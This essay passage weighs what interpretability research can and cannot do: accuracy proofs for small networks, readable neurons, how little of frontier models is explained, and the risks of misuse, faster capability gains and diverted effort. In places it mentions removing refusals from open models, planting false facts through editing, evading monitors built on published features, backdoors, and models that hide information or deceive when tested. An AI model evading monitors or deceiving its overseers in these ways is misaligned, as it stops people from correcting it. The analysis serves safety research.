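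*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes these proofs as a way to test explanations, because a precise explanation allows a better guarantee. Wu and colleagues used them this way on 100 networks that combine rearrangements. They built an idealised network that followed their explanation exactly, measured the right answer's lead over the next-highest-scoring answer, and calculated how far the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. If the lead is 10 points and the scores differ by at most 4, the real network must also be right. If they could differ by 12, the proof fails for that input.

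The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for trying every input. It guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, but gave no useful guarantee for about half. Many of the failures were networks that did not fit the explanation, which the researchers discovered only when they inspected them after the proofs failed. The proof based on the coset explanation could not guarantee accuracy above zero for any network. This is not strong evidence against the coset explanation, because the researchers may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions when they turned it into a proof.

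The networks were trained on the same task in the same way, except for their random starting points, but the explanation held for only about half of them. Companies often retrain and update their models, so they might have to repeat any proof for each new version.

### What these proofs leave open

Gross and colleagues say a key obstacle to keeping such proofs short is that small errors build up. Suppose an explanation has ten steps, and each could be wrong by up to 10 per cent. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel and leave a total error of around 30 per cent. But a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which all ten steps are 10 per cent too high and the result is about 160 per cent too high. In one calculation on their small models, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors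 do not build up.

One suggestion is that future work might settle for guarantees about the typical case. This seems reasonable if the unexplained part of a model is noise, but less so if it may contain a dangerous mechanism, which would not behave like random error.

A guarantee of 95.3 per cent would also do little to rule out a backdoor, which might need the model to fail on only one input. The model that picks the largest of four numbers has about 16.8 million possible inputs, and it could be wrong on nearly 800,000 of them and still meet the guarantee.

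Finally, a proof needs an exact statement of what the model should do. "Give the largest number" is easy to state exactly, but nobody has an equally exact definition of deceiving a user. Even with a complete account of a model's computation, people would have to agree on which computations count as deception before they could prove that the model performs none of them.

### Evidence that networks may be easier to read

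Developers might avoid some of these difficulties by training networks that are easier to understand. In November 2025, OpenAI researchers described weight-sparse transformers, in which training forces most weights to be zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. The researchers could then isolate small circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in code with the same kind of mark that opened it. If a developer kept only that circuit, nothing unexplained would remain. But such a circuit does only one simple task, and the models were far less capable than commercial ones.

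Other researchers think that ordinary networks are already easier to interpret than most of the field assumed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that a model's circuits involve relatively few neurons. Cammarata goes further and argues that most individual neurons have an understandable function. If so, researchers could study a network directly, without having to trust a stand-in for it.

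A famous neuron in an early image model responded to both cats and cars, and many researchers took this as a sign that networks pack unrelated concepts together. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. Cammarata also argues that neurons tend to develop new uses related to their original one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final result might think these uses were unrelated.

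Image networks remained readable across a 300-fold range of sizes, with neurons in the smaller ones covering broader concepts. Cammarata reports similar results for language models with up to trillions of weights. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), a reader's summary of the essay, adds that sparse autoencoders had mostly found copies of existing neurons.

Two studies published the following month support part of this. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Cammarata's company, Goodfire, found that neurons can be described concisely and that researchers can predict when they will activate. The second study is a more independent check because Shone and Dunlap did it at Anthropic. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

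The same studies also suggest why readable neurons might not be enough to prove that a dangerous mechanism is absent. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second use involving tornadoes. A short description could easily leave out the rare use, but researchers looking for hidden dangers need to find uses like this. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, because the model recalls the fact through several paths. If dangerous abilities work the same way, finding one path would not show that researchers had found every path.

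*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Nanda found it interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. Both commented before the two later studies came out, which do more to support the claim than to show that it is important. Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

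### How much of a frontier model anyone can explain

Researchers have no agreed measure of how much of a model people understand, and published figures differ enormously. Jacob Hilton wrote in response to Cammarata's essay that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton works at the Alignment Research Center, which funded the proofs by Gross and colleagues. Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, found that roughly 90 per cent of the units examined had one main job. Amodei's figures from 2025 implied that Anthropic had found at most 3 per cent of the concepts in one of its models.

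These figures measure different things, and none is the share of a model's behaviour that has been explained. Amodei counted concepts, and Cammarata counted units with a recognisable function. Hilton's figure is a judgement about the model's whole computation, which depends on how neurons work together. Because of this, even a complete list of what each neuron does would not show that a dangerous mechanism is absent.

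Hilton's standard is the relevant one for proving absence. By it, researchers can explain almost none of a frontier model's behaviour, although they can partly explain particular episodes. One reason is the amount of computation current methods need. Barez and colleagues report that training a cross-layer transcoder, a stand-in used to trace circuits, can take thousands of hours of processor time for a model with 9 billion weights, and they consider this approach intractable for frontier models. Many recent models also send each input through only a few of the many small networks in each layer, sometimes chosen from 256 or more, so researchers would have a huge number of possible paths to examine.

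Automated research could reduce the cost, and readable neurons would remove some of the need for stand-ins. So *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* may have been too pessimistic when it judged near-complete understanding far out of reach. But the standard for proving absence is very high. In a model with a million neurons, explaining 97 per cent would leave 30,000 unexplained, which could be more than enough for a dangerous mechanism.

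## Misuse, faster capability gains and effort taken from other work

Studying a model's internals can leave people less safe by giving them false confidence, but it can also do so when the findings are correct. Someone may use a correct finding to make a model worse, or a developer may use it to build more powerful models before anyone knows how to make them safe. The researchers might also have prevented more harm by working on something else.

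### Changing a model for the worse

Methods for changing a model's behaviour work for harmful purposes as well as good ones. Barez and colleagues point out that the editing methods that correct a model's factual errors can also introduce new ones, and that steering can strengthen a harmful tendency as easily as weaken it. People have already used knowledge of where refusals arise to remove them from open models.

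Better editing methods can make misuse harder to notice. Early methods such as ROME often damaged a model's other abilities, which might have alerted anyone who tested the edited model. Newer methods do much less damage. This helps a clinic update a drug's maximum dose, but it would also help someone plant one false dose in a model that still passed every general medical test.

Publishing how a safeguard works can also weaken it. If a company's monitor relies on publicly known features, attackers can look for requests that don't activate them. Barez and colleagues think sufficiently capable models might learn to hide information from published methods.

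Most people cannot steer or edit a commercial model, because they use it through a website and have no access to its weights. The danger of misuse is greater with open models, because anyone can download them and the developer cannot recall them. A developer could also misuse its own model, for instance by giving it a subtle political bias like that of AuditBench's pro-Russian model.

Customers would struggle to discover that bias themselves, which is one reason to want open research and outside scrutiny. Barez and colleagues do not think the risk of misuse justifies restricting interpretability research. They argue that better understanding of complex systems has often helped both attackers and defenders, and that openness lets outsiders repeat experiments and find hidden failures. Both revisions to the explanation of networks that combine rearrangements came from people who could read and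 check the earlier work.

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues give another example, in which two papers reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right but had used methods too inconsistent to compare. Lan and colleagues think many findings go unused in areas such as medical AI because nobody can certify that they are valid. Secrecy would make findings even harder to certify.

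Outside scrutiny does not require publishing everything. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. They work in a secure environment at the company, under rules about conflicts of interest and publication. Those rules may matter a good deal because OpenAI has also considered buying Goodfire, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*.

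Barez and colleagues suggest that researchers whose findings could help attackers work with the developer to fix the fault before publishing, and withhold the details if the potential harm is great enough. They also suggest testing safeguards against attackers who know exactly how the safeguards work. If a company's safeguards withstand those tests, it loses much less when their design becomes public.

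### The debate over publication

Another worry is that understanding models makes it easier to build more capable ones. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?*, described several ways this could happen. Researchers might find an improvement directly, or their findings might give someone else an idea for a better design. Their tools might also let developers test changes faster. For example, a tool that shows whether a network has learned a concept can help its developer find out sooner whether a round of training worked. Being able to inspect a model in this way also makes it easier to repair.

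There was little evidence of any of this in 2023. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of two papers on improving models that drew on Anthropic's study of attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in a text. One paper that caused concern, H3, proposed an alternative to the transformer. In a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post about H3, Chan wrote that researchers had credited interpretability with earlier advances, but none of these, as far as Chan knew, had contributed to state-of-the-art models.

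Hobbhahn and Chan recommended that researchers publish their work widely unless it had a high potential to improve capabilities, in which case they should share it with only a few trusted people at first. They thought fundamental insights were riskier than probes or the discovery of one more circuit. They also advised caution because nobody can take back a publication.

The people they consulted disagreed. Nate Soares, a researcher who has long warned about advanced AI, wanted a large community whose members shared their findings only with each other. Nanda thought that "do no harm" was too high a standard for a field that wanted to grow, and that research too harmful to publish was mostly not worth doing. Another contributor expected that as a method became more useful for safety, it would also become more useful for capabilities. If so, the lack of capability gains in 2023 was a sign that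 the field had not yet understood much.

A harsher argument from the same year was that interpretability is dangerous if it gives people a clearer picture of a model's thinking without a reliable way to change it, and that research that helps people steer a model is less dangerous. On this view, even a laboratory that did only interpretability research would have a problem, because other companies would use whatever it published to build stronger models, while anything it kept secret could not make their models safer.

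I think this argument is wrong about which methods are safer. Monitors and release decisions can prevent harm even when nobody can change the model. Steering, which is safer according to the argument, is one of the methods most open to misuse. But the argument is right that an insight can reach companies that care only about its commercial value.

Defenders of publication replied that far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability, so sharing results speeds up the smaller field proportionally more. One commenter quoted the writer 1a3orn, who expected interpretability to improve through many small contributions to shared software, as other technologies have. 1a3orn would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone could then look inside their models relatively easily. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much people could learn by looking, which was mostly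 guesswork in 2023.

### Newer evidence on capabilities

Interpretability has since become more closely tied to improving models. Chris Potts argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that sustained study of attention, including "attention sinks" (positions in a text that attract a lot of attention whatever they contain), has led to many fundamental improvements. Much of this work combined informal analysis with trial and error, but Potts counts it as interpretability and wants more methods that lead from analysis to improvement.

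*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports "initial success" in using a model's internals to design reinforcement learning. For example, some researchers have used attention patterns to shape rewards or to decide how to sample a model's attempts. The survey describes turning such insights into systematic improvements as an open challenge.

Goodfire is pursuing this commercially. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes a plan to control what a model learns from each example. If a model trains on text that does arithmetic in the style of a pirate, it gets better at arithmetic but also starts talking like a pirate. To separate the two, researchers calculate how much the example would affect each feature from a sparse autoencoder:

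effect on a feature = average over the text of (feature's strength × (feature's direction · direction in which training pushes the activations))

In the three-activation network, the angry French message scored 5 for both anger and French. If training pushed its activations along (1, 0, 0), the effect would be 5 × 0.6 = 3 for anger and 5 × 0.8 = 4 for French. A developer teaching the model French would want to keep the effect on French and block the effect on anger. Goodfire reports that deleting the unwanted direction from the update fails, because the model learns to express the concept in another way, but that other algorithms work.

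If this works well, a model could learn more from less data, which is one of Goodfire's stated aims. The same method could stop a model from picking up a harmful tendency, so it would be hard to publish the safety benefit without the capability benefit. In response to worries about AI systems improving themselves, Goodfire says it is not trying to build a general superintelligence and does not need one for its scientific goals. Other companies could still use its methods for different purposes.

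Interpretability may also reduce performance less than many people assumed. In 2023 Stephen Casper, another of the researchers consulted, observed that making a network more interpretable usually made it less capable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Adebayo, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs trained to be interpretable from the start. The model can trace its output to parts of the prompt, to recognisable concepts and to training data, and it is competitive with open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Those models came from other developers and differ from it in many ways, so the comparison does not show that interpretability reduced the computation needed.

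This evidence makes the worry more credible than it was in 2023, but it does not show that interpretability has contributed much to the rapid progress of the most capable models. They might have advanced almost as fast without it. Capability gains are dangerous when they outpace the safeguards they require, but some gains also improve safety. For example, Goodfire's researchers made Gemma both more useful and less likely to mislead people by training it to make fewer false claims.

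### Using faster debugging to release sooner

A developer can also lose a safety gain through how it uses the time saved. In the 2023 debate, James Payor described interpretability as providing "slack" that capabilities research then uses up. Suppose the clinic's developer knows of 12 faults in a new model, each of which would cause two dangerous answers a week. Each repair takes two weeks, and the developer plans to spend ten weeks on repairs before release. A newer model will replace this one in 30 weeks. An insight then halves the repair time.

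| What the developer does | Faults repaired | Weeks in use | Dangerous answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no insight | 5 | 20 | 280 |
| Uses the insight and keeps the release date | 10 | 20 | 80 |
| Uses the insight and releases two weeks early | 8 | 22 | 176 |
| Uses the insight and releases five weeks early | 5 | 25 | 350 |

In the last row, the insight leads to 70 additional dangerous answers compared with not having it. Patients also get five more weeks of useful answers, and the model is no more dangerous per answer. But if the clinic's old system was safer, patients are worse off during those weeks. A developer could also use up the gain by giving the model riskier work.

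There seems to be no documented case of a company releasing a model earlier because interpretability had made debugging faster. Such a case would be hard to recognise, since outsiders rarely know when the company would otherwise have released the model. Anthropic's decision to leave the impossible tasks out of Mythos 5's training shows a related pressure but had nothing to do with faster debugging.

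To check for this effect, someone could ask a developer to record its planned release date and known faults before it adopts a new tool. If the release date then moves earlier and the number of unrepaired faults stays the same, the developer has used the gain to release sooner.

### What else the effort could buy

Interpretability takes up a substantial share of a small field. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety. His counts for organisations classed under interpretability add up to about 122, or a fifth of the total. This share is rough because each organisation has only one category. All 40 people counted at Anthropic fall under interpretability, and none of Google DeepMind's team do. McAleese based the numbers on staff pages, LinkedIn and published work, and several commenters thought they were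 too low.

Private investment in interpretability has grown quickly. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) reports that the investment valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion. The Information reported that OpenAI later considered a price of more than $5 billion for the company. These sums show that companies expect interpretability to be useful, but don't measure how much harm it prevents. Goodfire describes its platform as a way to improve models' behaviour, monitor models in use and make scientific discoveries, so only part of the money is for safety.

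How much interpretability takes from other safety work depends on what its funders and researchers would have done otherwise. Goodfire's investors would probably not have given $150 million to a charity that tests AI models. A commenter in the publication debate who taught at the University of Melbourne pointed out that many academics who might take up interpretability would otherwise work on capabilities. Other safety research loses nothing when these academics are recruited, but it does lose effort when an experienced safety researcher moves from monitoring to interpretability.

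Barez and colleagues advise estimating how much safety interpretability would add, compared with other uses of the same resources, before investing heavily in it. They worry that too much investment could delay protections such as safety training and behavioural safeguards. They also count what society would lose if companies waited for complete understanding before releasing useful systems. The relevant comparison is how much one more researcher or dollar would add in each area, because a field that has achieved a lot may have little use for more money.

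One alternative, developing training methods that reduce misbehaviour, now takes much less effort. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents invented such methods for ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy. Each attempt trained a model for about 30 minutes on one processor. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers who each had up to eight hours.

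Training a single stand-in model for tracing circuits can take two thousand hours of processor time. The same time would cover the training in about 4,000 of those attempts, though not running the agents or testing the results. For a failure that researchers can already measure well, the automated method looks like a better use of additional funding. It is less helpful for a failure that has no good test, such as deception by a model that can detect when it is being tested. Interpretability has more to offer there, so the better use of funding depends on the hazard.

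### Adding the costs to a judgement

For a single advance, the overall effect on harm is roughly

net harm prevented = harm prevented in use − added misuse − harm from faster capabilities − harm the best alternative would have prevented

In the earlier example of a company with AI agents, understanding a fault helped the company repair it faster, which prevented 45 harmful acts. Suppose publishing that insight enables 5 harmful acts elsewhere, and the company also releases its next model half a month early, which causes 15 more. If the researchers could have prevented 20 acts by improving an ordinary monitor instead, the net gain is 45 − 5 − 15 − 20 = 5. A modest error in any of these numbers could turn the gain into a loss.

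Effort taken from other work is easy to count twice. If a tester has compared the advance with the best alternative use of the same money and staff, that comparison already includes the 20 acts, and the tester should not subtract them again. The misuse figure also needs a baseline, so it should include only harm that attackers could not have caused just as easily without the finding.

Some of these harms occur outside the system that the advance was meant to improve. The company's own agents may become safer while someone else uses the published finding to damage an open model. Someone assessing only one system can leave that harm out if they say so, but anyone judging whether the research made people safer has to include it.

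The downsides also vary with the kind of advance. A probe that a company keeps private gives attackers little help, whereas a published method for editing open models may help them a lot. A general insight into how networks learn is more likely to speed up capabilities than the diagnosis of one fault. Judging every project by the average for the field would overstate the downsides of the private probe and understate those of the general insight.

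The effect on capabilities is the hardest to estimate, because even a small chance of a serious accident can outweigh everything else. If an insight had a 1 in 1,000 chance of bringing forward an accident that harmed 100,000 people, the expected number of people harmed would be 100. Nobody can measure such a probability well, but an assessor can calculate how high it would have to be to cancel the benefits, and then ask whether a probability that high is plausible for that insight.
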